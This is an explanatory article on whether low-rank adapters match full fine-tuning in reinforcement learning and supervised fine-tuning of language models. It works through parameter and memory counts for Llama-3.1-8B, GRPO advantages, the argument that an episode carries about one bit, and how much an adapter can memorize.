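# Whether low-rank adapters are enough for reinforcement learning and for supervised fine-tuning of language models

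## How adapters, supervised fine-tuning and policy-gradient training work

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to train a large language model further. It freezes the model's weights and trains only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. The alternative, full fine-tuning, updates every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), at Microsoft, introduced the method in *LoRA* and tried it on models up to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, call LoRA the de facto standard for fine-tuning on a limited budget.

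Developers use both techniques for two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) of example texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. *LoRA Without Regret*, an essay published in September 2025 by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that even the smallest adapter matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. It also reports that in supervised fine-tuning an adapter keeps up until the dataset is too large for it.

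### The adapter and its rank

Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices. A layer takes a vector of numbers $x$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get the output $Wx$. Hu and colleagues leave $W$ alone and add the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, then $B$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns. The researcher chooses $r$, which is called the rank. The full matrix holds $d_{out} \times d_{in}$ numbers, while the adapter holds only $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall scale (Thinking Machines Lab uses 32), and dividing by $r$ keeps the early updates about the same size at every rank. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero and training begins from exactly the original model.

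An adapter of rank $r$ can shift a matrix's output in at most $r$ independent directions. At $r = 1$, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$, so the adapter adds $b$ times the number $a \cdot x$ to the output, up to the constant scale. Training can give $a$ and $b$ any direction and length, but for every input the shift is along $b$, in proportion to $a \cdot x$. Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can shift its output in up to 4,096 independent directions.

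The limit applies to each matrix separately. Rank-1 adapters on 224 matrices provide 224 directions of change, one per matrix, and the nonlinear parts of the network lie between them, so the limit is less severe than "rank 1" may suggest. Hu and colleagues point out that adapters on every matrix roughly recover the expressiveness of full fine-tuning once $r$ reaches the rank of the original weights.

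After training, the researcher can add $BA$ to $W$ once and run the model at its original speed, or keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it in when needed. Hu and colleagues calculate that storing 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 takes about 354 GB as one model plus 100 adapters, compared with about 35 TB as full copies.

### Counting the parameters of a rank-1 adapter

Thinking Machines Lab ran part of its reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each of its 32 layers has seven large matrices. Four belong to attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and three to the feed-forward block, which processes each position by itself. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a vector width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 14,336 and 8 key/value heads. The configuration printed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate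 PDE Dynamics* (2025) adds that each head has 128 dimensions, so the key and value matrices have only 8 × 128 = 1,024 outputs. At rank 1 every matrix costs its input width plus its output width:

| Matrix | Input | Output | Rank-1 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
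| Feed-forward gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| One layer | | | 81,920 |
| All 32 layers | | | 2,621,440 |

That is about 0.03% of the model. Thinking Machines Lab gives the figure as 3 million. The difference seems to be more than rounding, because the essay lists 0.70 billion parameters for all layers at rank 256, whereas 256 × 2,621,440 is only 0.67 billion. The numbers agree if the final output matrix, which turns the last vector into a score for each of 128,256 vocabulary entries, also has an adapter. That adapter would add 132,352 parameters at rank 1 and bring the total to 2.75 million, which does not affect the argument.

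### What an adapter saves in memory

Training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) stores extra numbers for every parameter it trains. Adam, the usual optimizer, stores a running average of the gradient and a running average of its square. The standard accounting comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on memory in large-scale training, which counts 16 bytes per parameter when training mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. The weight and the gradient take 2 bytes each. The other 12 bytes hold the optimizer state, which is a 32-bit copy of the weight and Adam's two averages, at 4 bytes each. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same convention, and Li and colleagues quote it as a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion parameters.

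For a model of 8 billion parameters, and the rank-1 adapter counted above, this gives:

| | Bytes per parameter | Full fine-tuning | Rank-1 adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 2 | none | 16 GB |
| Trained weights | 2 | 16 GB | 5 MB |
| Gradients | 2 | 16 GB | 5 MB |
| Optimizer state | 12 | 96 GB | 31 MB |
| Total | | 128 GB | 16.04 GB |

Both columns exclude activations, the intermediate results kept for the backward pass, which take up more memory as batch size and text length grow. Even without them, full fine-tuning does not fit on one Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU with 80 GB of memory, while the adapter leaves most of that memory free. Rank has a modest effect on memory use. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the essay's results with the company's open-source training library, recommends rank 256 for supervised fine-tuning. An adapter of that rank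 has 0.7 billion parameters and adds about 11 GB to the 16 GB of frozen weights.

The eightfold saving depends on the assumption of 16 bytes per parameter. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reported a drop in memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, a factor of about 3.4. The 350 GB equals 175 billion frozen weights at 2 bytes each. The 1.2 TB is roughly 7 bytes per parameter, so their full fine-tuning setup evidently stored much less than the assumed 16 bytes.

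### What it saves in computation

The saving in arithmetic is smaller. Thinking Machines Lab derives it for a square matrix of size $N \times N$, counting multiply-adds for each token. Full fine-tuning needs three operations of $N^2$ multiply-adds each:

- the forward pass computes $Wx$;
- the backward pass sends the gradient back through $W$ to the earlier layers;
- the backward pass also computes the gradient for $W$ itself.

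With an adapter, the frozen matrix still takes part in the first two, since signals have to pass through it in both directions, but it no longer needs a gradient of its own. That leaves $2N^2$. The thin matrices $A$ and $B$ hold $Nr$ numbers each and need all three operations, which adds $6Nr$. The ratio is

$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{N}$$

At $N = 4{,}096$, training a rank-1 adapter takes 66.7% of the computation of full fine-tuning. A rank-256 adapter takes 79%, so the quoted figure of two-thirds applies only at low ranks.

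Adapters save less time in real runs than the formula predicts. The derivation leaves out the computation inside attention, which Thinking Machines Lab says could be significant for long texts. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per GPU with adapters and 32.5 without, which is about a quarter less time per token rather than the predicted third. Reinforcement learning also has to generate the answers it trains on, and according to the documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, generation is often the main bottleneck. If generation took two-thirds of a run, a one-third saving on the rest would shorten the whole run by only a ninth. The practical benefit of adapters is therefore mostly that they save memory.

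### Two training objectives

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, and $p_\theta$ the probability that the model with trained parameters $\theta$ assigns to a token. The supervised loss on one example is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Lowering the loss makes each token of the example more probable, given what precedes it.

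Reinforcement learning has no example to imitate. The model samples an answer of its own, and in the simplest case a rule then checks it, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution, and returns 1 or 0. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. One sampled answer, from prompt to last token, together with its reward makes up an episode. A policy-gradient method then makes the answer more or less likely according to its advantage $A$ (a single number, not the adapter matrix), which is the reward minus some baseline. Leaving aside how each method averages over tokens, the two update directions are

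$$\text{supervised:}\quad \sum_t 1 \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$$\text{policy gradient:}\quad \sum_t A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Zhihong Shao and colleagues make this comparison in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and call the factor that multiplies the gradient the gradient coefficient. It is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning it can also be negative, so that the update lowers the answer's probability, or zero, so that the answer has no effect.

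The two methods also differ in where $y$ comes from, which the formulas don't show. Supervised examples come from a fixed dataset and may contain tokens that the model would almost never have produced. Policy-gradient training is on-policy, or close to it, meaning that the model trains on text it has just generated itself.

### One group of eight answers

PPO, an older method, gets the baseline from a second model, typically of comparable size, trained to estimate the expected reward. Shao and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the second model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

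Suppose the model answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right three times. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the mean reward is 0.375. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives an advantage of +0.625 for each correct answer and −0.375 for each wrong one. If a correct answer is 400 tokens long, the update multiplies the gradients of all 400 tokens by +0.625, including those in the step that solved the problem, the filler words and any error the model later repaired. If a wrong answer is 900 tokens long, the update multiplies all 900 gradients by −0.375, even if the first 850 tokens are correct algebra. Each token has its own gradient, but the reward affects the update only through the one number that multiplies all the gradients in an answer.

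GRPO as first published also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here that is 0.484, so the two advantages become +1.29 and −0.77. The exact values depend on how the standard deviation is computed, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The sample formula, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +1.21 and −0.72. When rewards are 0 or 1, the fraction of correct answers determines both values, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) states explicitly.

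The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a token in a long answer counts for less. It also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removed both divisions because they bias training, and named the result Dr. GRPO. Thinking Machines Lab also only subtracts the group mean. In all of these variants, the reward treats every token within an answer the same.

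If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update. This is common with hard problems. In the training runs of *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which also used groups of eight, the hardest class of prompts produced a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. A variant called DAPO removes these groups in a step its developers call dynamic sampling. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses all three methods.

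The one-number description has exceptions. GRPO's full formula includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which varies from token to token. So do the correction factors that some implementations apply when the model has changed slightly since it generated the answers. But both are computed from the model's own probabilities and contain no information about whether the answer was right, and Hugging Face's trainer leaves the penalty off by default. Process supervision, which *DeepSeekMath* also describes, is a more substantial exception. A reward model scores each reasoning step, so tokens in different parts of an answer can have different advantages. With a single reward at the end, all tokens in an answer have the same advantage, and Thinking Machines Lab argues from this that an episode provides only about one bit of information.

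Both update rules work for an adapter as they do for the whole model, except that $\theta$ now stands only for the entries of the two thin matrices. Thinking Machines Lab claims that, with the right settings, training an adapter matches training every weight in most post-training, both in final performance and in the number of examples needed to reach it. If so, a researcher with a single 80 GB GPU can run the same experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model as a laboratory that trains every weight, and can expect the same results. If adapters do perform worse, the results may be misleading. A model that fails to acquire some behavior under reinforcement learning may have failed because the reward does not produce it, or because 2.6 million parameters could not express the change, and the researcher could not determine which from the experiment alone.

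## The argument that an episode carries about one bit

Thinking Machines Lab expected small adapters to be enough for reinforcement learning, because policy-gradient training gives a model very little information to store. The argument has five steps:

1. In a policy-gradient update, the reward enters only through the advantage.
2. An update therefore carries no more bits about the reward than the advantage does, which is about one bit per episode when an answer is simply right or wrong.
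3. A run on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, with 32 sampled answers per problem, delivers at most 320,000 bits.
4. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about eight times as many parameters.
5. The size of the adapter therefore does not limit what the model learns.

The estimate of at most 320,000 bits holds up well for maths problems with a single right answer, where the true maximum is even lower. But the conclusion about adapter size also requires that a low-rank adapter can make the change the model needs, which only experiments can establish.

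### Entropy and mutual information

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The entropy $H$ of an unknown quantity is the average number of bits gained by learning its value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the correct answer to a multiple-choice question with four equally likely options has an entropy of 2 bits.

Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, is the average amount by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Suppose a student guesses the answer to a question with four equally likely options, and the grader replies only "right" or "wrong". A quarter of the time the reply is "right", and the student gains the full 2 bits. Otherwise three options remain, so the uncertainty drops from 2 bits to $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits and the student gains 0.42 bits. The average gain is 0.81 bits, which is the entropy of a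 reward that comes up "right" a quarter of the time. A student who reads the correct option off the answer key gains 2 bits every time.

The data-processing inequality is the rule that processing data cannot add information about its source. If a program computes its output only from "option A" and "wrong", that output cannot reveal more about the answer key than those two facts do, even if it contains billions of numbers.

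### From the reward to the update

Thinking Machines Lab applies the inequality to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Let $\tau$ be the sampled answer and $R$ the reward function, which the model does not know. In a maths task, $R$ amounts to the answer key. The update is

$$G = S \cdot \text{Adv}, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

$S$ is a vector with one entry for every trained parameter, and $\text{Adv}$ is the advantage. The model wrote its answer without seeing the key, so $S$ reveals nothing about $R$ beyond what earlier training had already revealed. The essay then derives

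$$I(G;R \mid \text{history}) \le I((S,\text{Adv});R \mid \text{history}) = I(\text{Adv};R \mid S,\text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv})$$

The left-hand side is the information that one update provides about the reward function, given everything that happened earlier in the run. The first inequality is the data-processing inequality, which applies because $G$ is computed from $S$ and $\text{Adv}$. The equality holds because $S$ alone provides no information about $R$, so all the information in the pair comes from the advantage. Finally, a variable cannot provide more information than its entropy, and an advantage with $B$ possible values has an entropy of at most $\log_2 B$, which is 1 bit for two values.

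With a constant baseline, once the model has written its answer, only two updates are possible, one for "right" and one for "wrong". In full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model, each update is a list of 8 billion numbers, but the reward only selects which of the two to apply. The one-bit limit therefore does not depend on the size of the model or the length of the answer.

With GRPO's group baseline, an answer's advantage also depends on the other answers' rewards, and in a group of eight it can take 15 different values, from −7/8 to +7/8. One advantage can therefore have an entropy above 1 bit. But the eight right-or-wrong rewards determine all eight advantages, so the group still provides at most 8 bits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit as $k \cdot H(R)$ bits for $k$ answers to a prompt, where $R$ is the reward of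 one answer.

Yingru Li reached a similar bound in *Information Bandwidth in Reinforcement Learning*. According to Lu's summary in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning* (2025), an episode provides at most $\log_2 B$ bits when one advantage multiplies the whole answer. Lu defines $B$ as the batch size, while Thinking Machines Lab defines it as the number of distinct advantage values, which gives a different number. Adding up $\log_2 B$ over a large batch would count the same rewards several times.

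For a problem with one right answer, even $k$ bits is an overestimate, because the rewards show only which of the sampled final answers is correct, if any. If eight attempts produce five different final answers, there are six possibilities (one of the five is right, or none is), so the rewards provide at most $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. Thirty-two attempts produce at most 32 different answers, and so provide at most $\log_2 33$, or about 5 bits.

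### How many bits a whole run delivers

With 10,000 problems, 32 answers each and one bit per answer, training provides at most 320,000 bits. Thinking Machines Lab gives a rank-1 adapter 3 million parameters, almost 10 times that number. With the 2.62 million parameters counted earlier, the ratio is 8.2. Parameters and bits are different units, but the essay cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would double the ratio.

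One bit per episode is a maximum. As Toby Ord notes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an episode reaches it only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the entropy of the reward is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Pass rate | Bits per episode | Bits from 320,000 episodes |
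|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 320,000 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 150,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 26,000 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

A model that is right 99% of the time gets 0.081 bits per episode, the same as one that is right 1% of the time. Real runs mix easy and hard problems, so their total falls somewhere below 320,000 bits. Thinking Machines Lab points out that, at the extreme, a model that never earns a reward has an advantage with zero entropy and learns nothing. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) uses the term "zero-reward cliff" for prompts where this happens and proposes a way to recover a gradient from them. Adding parameters to the adapter would not help in this case, because there is no information to store.

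The limit of about 5 bits per problem lowers the total further. If every MATH problem has one correct answer and the checker makes no mistakes, 10,000 problems provide at most about 50,000 bits, less than a sixth of the published figure. A rank-1 adapter then has about 50 parameters per bit.

Thinking Machines Lab also applies the count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That makes 5,324,800 episodes, which matches the essay's figure of 5.3 million, and at one bit each they provide at most 5.3 million bits. If every question had a single right answer, 16 attempts would provide at most $\log_2 17 = 4.1$ bits, and the total would drop to about 1.4 million bits.

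The essay compares the 5.3 million bits with the number of parameters in "a low-rank LoRA". On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 adapter would have only half as many parameters as there are bits, and the adapter would need rank 3 to have more. An adapter of the same rank has more parameters on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is a far larger model. Thinking Machines Lab predicts from this comparison that training with an adapter can replicate DeepSeek's results. The essay reports no such replication, so the R1-Zero figures are an application of the argument, not evidence for it.

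### What else training writes into the weights

The bound applies only to the information that updates carry about the reward function. Each update also depends on the sampled text, so two runs with the same problems but different random samples end with different weights. If the reward were a coin flip, the updates would still move the weights, even though they would contain no information about any answer key. An adapter has to accommodate all of these changes, including the random ones.

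Morris and colleagues argue that the text the model samples is mostly noise and that all the relevant information is in the reward. Features of an answer that lead to success consistently occur with high rewards, so their effects add up over many samples, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. A supervised example doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn both the useful and the incidental ones. Morris and colleagues state that the link between this argument and small adapters is a hypothesis. The cancellation is also incomplete in any finite run. For example, averaging over 32 independent answers reduces random variation by a factor of about 5.7 ($\sqrt{32}$).

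One can also defend the count without assuming that noise cancels. Given the original model, the training program, the problems and the seed used to generate random numbers, the sequence of rewards determines every token the model samples and every update to its weights, provided the hardware gives identical results each time. In principle, then, someone with the same inputs could rebuild the trained weights exactly, noise included, from 320,000 bits of rewards. This holds for both full fine-tuning and adapters.

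But decoding that description requires running the whole training again, whereas an adapter's stored numbers can change the model only through a matrix product. A short description of the trained model therefore does not guarantee that an adapter with the same number of bits can reproduce the model.

The information count also doesn't measure how much useful training is left. Suppose one of the model's 32 attempts at a problem is correct. A perfect record of the run now contains the answer, so further rewards on that problem add no information about the answer key. They may still help the model, because it can't yet give the right answer reliably. Morris and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning succeeded, under certain settings, with a single training example. The answer key to one problem contains few bits, so most of the improvement in such a run must have come from better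 use of abilities the model already had.

### Storage and expressivity

An adapter may have enough parameters to store the information and still be unable to make the required change. For example, a model might improve if training added 0.1 times the identity matrix to a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which would add a tenth of the input to the output. One number describes this change completely. A rank-1 adapter has 8,192 numbers, but it can shift the output along only one direction, while the required change affects all 4,096 directions equally. The best rank-1 approximation captures 1/4,096 of the change, measured by the sum of squared entries.

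Because a network has many layers, an adapter might achieve the same behavior through different weight changes. Whether it can do so for the changes that reinforcement learning makes has to be tested by experiment and can't be determined by counting bits. Lu overlooks this when he concludes that the information bottleneck determines the required capacity and that full fine-tuning has no essential advantage. Thinking Machines Lab is more careful, acknowledging that an adapter with enough capacity to store the information may still not learn as efficiently as full fine-tuning. It also separately requires adapters on all layers, especially the feed-forward ones.

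Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, where they measured how few bits an adapter needs to store a learned change. They first trained rank-64 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in four domains: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Each run had 200 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, for a total of 102,400 episodes. They then trained a far smaller adapter to imitate each of the originals, with 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in total. Finally, they rounded every number to one of five values and compressed the result.

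The compressed students keep 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy:

| Domain | Bits in the student adapter | Teacher's training episodes per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,426 | 30 |
| General knowledge | 3,710 | 28 |
| Mathematics | 7,726 | 13 |
| Database queries | 7,987 | 13 |

In all four domains, an adapter could express most of what the teacher had learned in far fewer bits than the teacher had training episodes. This eases the concern about expressivity, at least for a small model on tasks of this type. The 84–97% refers to accuracy, not improvement over the original model, so the students kept a smaller share of the improvement wherever the original model could already solve some of the problems. The teachers were themselves adapters, so the experiment does not show what full fine-tuning would have added. The bit counts exclude the fixed matrices through which the 3,984 numbers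 act, because these are the same for every student.

The students were also trained by distillation, so they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token, a much richer signal than a reward. On mathematics, Zhu and colleagues found that distillation into the small adapter produced rewards about 10% higher on average than reinforcement learning alone after the same number of steps. The adapter could hold a better solution than reinforcement learning had found in that time, so neither storage nor expressivity explains the shortfall.

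### Episodes that carry more than one bit

Many training runs use rewards with more than two values. In the database task of Zhu and colleagues, the reward is 1 for a correct result, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed query, so an episode can carry up to 1.58 bits. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) describes a run on grade-school maths that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting. The total can be 0, 0.1, 1 or 1.1, which allows up to 2 bits per episode. The extra bits barely affect the comparison with a rank-1 adapter.

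Ord observes that using a 32-bit number as the reward would raise the theoretical ceiling to 32 bits per episode. Over 320,000 episodes, that makes 10.2 million bits, about four times the number of parameters in the rank-1 adapter, so comparing bits with parameters would no longer show that the adapter has enough room. However, Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a reward.

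Rewards for individual steps or tokens can raise the limit much further. If a checker marked each of 1,000 tokens as right or wrong, one answer could carry up to 1,000 bits. In Li's analysis, as Lu reports it, using a separate advantage for each step raises the limit to the entropy of the rewards. If the only reward is a right-or-wrong mark at the end, that entropy is still at most 1 bit, however the method distributes credit among the tokens. The value model in PPO gives different tokens different advantages, but it learned to do so from the same final rewards, so it adds no new information. A reward model trained on human judgments of individual reasoning steps does add information from outside the run.

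The derivation also relies on the model writing its answer without seeing anything that depends on the answer key. This is true when the model solves a maths problem in one go, but less clear when it uses tools. In the database task, the model can run trial queries for up to five turns and see their results before it answers. A programming agent may see error messages from the tests that determine its reward. The text of the episode then contains information about the reward function, so $S$ is no longer independent of $R$ and the one-bit limit does not apply as derived.

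Thinking Machines Lab similarly restricts its claim to policy-gradient methods, saying that the limit may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-based methods, for example, train the model to predict what it will observe as well as to earn rewards, so it can learn from every observation.

### Learning speed and adapter size

The figure of one bit per episode also appears in a debate about how efficiently reinforcement learning uses computation. Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict every token of a text. He estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single reward, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. On long agentic tasks, with a million tokens or more per episode, it gets less than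 one millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

He checks the pretraining figure against the size of GPT-4, assuming about $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ training tokens. This gives roughly 3 bits of weight capacity per token, in line with his estimate, but only because he counts about 30 bits per parameter. At the 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines Lab cites, the capacity would be 0.2 bits per token. The factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 does not depend on this check, because it compares the information available, not the amount the weights retain.

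Ord warns that these are upper limits, and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely is. Beren Millidge's main argument in his reply, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), is that the few bits suffice because they concern exactly the goal of the training. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they train on but does little to broaden their abilities.

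Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that the information in a reward depends on the pass rate. A token to which the model gave probability $p$ provides $-\log_2 p$ bits when training reveals it, so less likely tokens provide more. When the pass rate is $p$, a right-or-wrong reward provides $H(p)$ bits on average, and this is close to zero when success is rare. At $p = 1\%$, the token provides 6.6 bits and the reward provides 0.08. For an untrained model that guesses among 100,000 possible tokens, the figures are 16.6 and 0.0002 bits. Patel concludes that pretraining has to bring the model to a reasonable pass rate before reinforcement learning can teach it much, and Millidge agrees on this point.

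Ord and Patel are concerned with how fast a model can learn, while the size of the adapter depends on how much it has to store by the end. Either can change without the other. If every answer in a run becomes ten times longer, the model receives a tenth as many bits per token, but the total and the adapter size it requires stay the same. Running ten times as many episodes raises the ceiling on the total tenfold without changing the rate. Slow learning is also no reason to prefer full fine-tuning, because the reward supplies the same number of bits whichever parameters the update changes.

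The mathematics that Thinking Machines Lab borrows was also a tool for studying speed. The essay compares its derivation to information-theoretic analyses of optimization algorithms. One example of this approach is *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (Braun, Guzmán and Pokutta, 2014), which treats optimization as a guessing game in which each query reveals a limited amount about a hidden string. It proves lower bounds on the number of queries an algorithm has to make, but sets no upper or lower limit on the number of parameters the algorithm may adjust.

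*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a small experiment that trained a simple network to memorize one number between 1 and $N$. With supervised training, the network needed 2 episodes at every $N$. With a right-or-wrong reward, it needed 19 episodes for $N = 10$, 129 for $N = 100$ and 599 for $N = 500$. The write-up presents this as confirmation of the one-bit argument, but a full bit per episode would identify one number out of 100 in seven episodes, since $2^7 = 128$. Training took 129 because a guess with a 1% chance of success provides only 0.08 bits. The results fit the entropy formula well, but they measure only how fast the network learns.

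The same experiment also tried to test adapter size by training a 1-billion-parameter language model with ranks from 1 to 32. Only 3 of the 120 runs learned the task. The write-up attributes the failure to the training settings, including a learning rate that was too low and a limit of 500 episodes. So few runs succeeded that the sweep provides no evidence about how large an adapter reinforcement learning needs.

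## What supervised fine-tuning asks an adapter to store

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a target for every token, so a dataset can supply far more information than the rewards in a reinforcement-learning run. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that training text requires a network to store about 1 bit per token, and that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. By these estimates, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 2.62 million parameters and could store the information from about 5 million tokens, while a rank-16 adapter could store the information from about 84 million.

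The count correctly predicts that adapters fall behind when a dataset has billions of tokens, but it is unreliable for smaller datasets. Adapters have done worse than full fine-tuning on datasets that, by this count, they had room to store several times over, and a rank-1 adapter can disrupt a model's existing knowledge after learning only ten facts.

### The description length of a dataset

The description length of a dataset is the length of the shortest message from which someone could rebuild it. Training loss gives an upper limit on this length. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the original model and the same training program. The sender compresses the first batch of text using the model's predictions, at a cost of $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token with probability $p$. The receiver decodes the batch, both train their copies of the model on it, and the sender compresses the next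 batch with the updated model. After one pass the receiver has the whole dataset, and the messages add up to

$$L = -\sum_i \log_2 p_i(x_i)$$

where $p_i(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to token $x_i$ just before training on it. This is the log loss summed over the first epoch. Later epochs add nothing, because the receiver already has the text.

Thinking Machines Lab gives a typical loss of 0.69 nats per token, which is 1 bit, and notes that the figure depends on the dataset and the size of the model. More recently, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on customer-service dialogues in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. After one epoch of full fine-tuning, its loss on unseen dialogues was 0.99, and it later settled at 0.89. If these figures are in nats, as is usual, they equal 1.4 and 1.3 bits.

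The model would need to store one bit per token to reproduce the dataset word for word. As Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges, learning that carries over to new text requires less. Suppose a model's loss averages 1 bit per token over the first epoch of a 100-million-token dataset, and after training is still 0.9 bits per token on new text of the same kind. About 90 million of the 100 million bits are then details that the model cannot predict in new text and has no reason to store. The other 10 million are a better estimate of how much it learned about the domain.

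### How much a parameter stores

The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, who trained models from scratch on the biographies of invented people. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The employer determines the place of work, and the other attributes are random, so the number of bits per person is

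$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47$$

Because the facts are random, a model must store them to answer questions about them reliably, so its answers can be used to measure how many bits it has stored. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times. At 100 appearances, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20 when seven out of eight training tokens were irrelevant text.

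The description length of these same biographies can far exceed what a model needs to store. In the main version of the dataset, every new copy of a biography uses randomly chosen sentence templates in a random order, which gives $50^6 \times 6!$ possible wordings, or about 43 bits of random choice per copy. A thousand copies of one person's biography therefore contain about 43,000 bits of wording and 47 bits of facts. First-epoch loss includes both, but to answer every question about the person, a model needs only the 47 bits and the templates, which are the same for everyone in the dataset.

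Later estimates for whole models are higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 3.6 bits per parameter from *How Much Can Language Models Memorize?*, where John Morris and colleagues used random data. But all of these figures are for training in which every weight can change. An adapter acts through a frozen network, so it might store less per parameter.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this directly. They trained adapters to memorize sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting it must come from storage. They increased the number of sequences until the total stored stopped rising. On a model of 2.2 million parameters, the results after 256,000 training steps were:

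| Trained parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| All weights (full fine-tuning) | 3.95 |
| Rank 16, all matrices | 3.40 |
| Rank 5, feed-forward matrices only | 3.06 |
| Rank 3, all matrices | 2.99 |
| Rank 1, all matrices | 2.39 |
| Rank 8, attention matrices only | 2.03 |

Rank-1 adapters on two larger models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per adapter parameter, and the figures were still rising when training stopped. So 2 bits per parameter is a reasonable estimate for an adapter, and probably a low one. Tan and colleagues calculate that the about 40 million parameters in a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, of random data, but they did not test models of that size.

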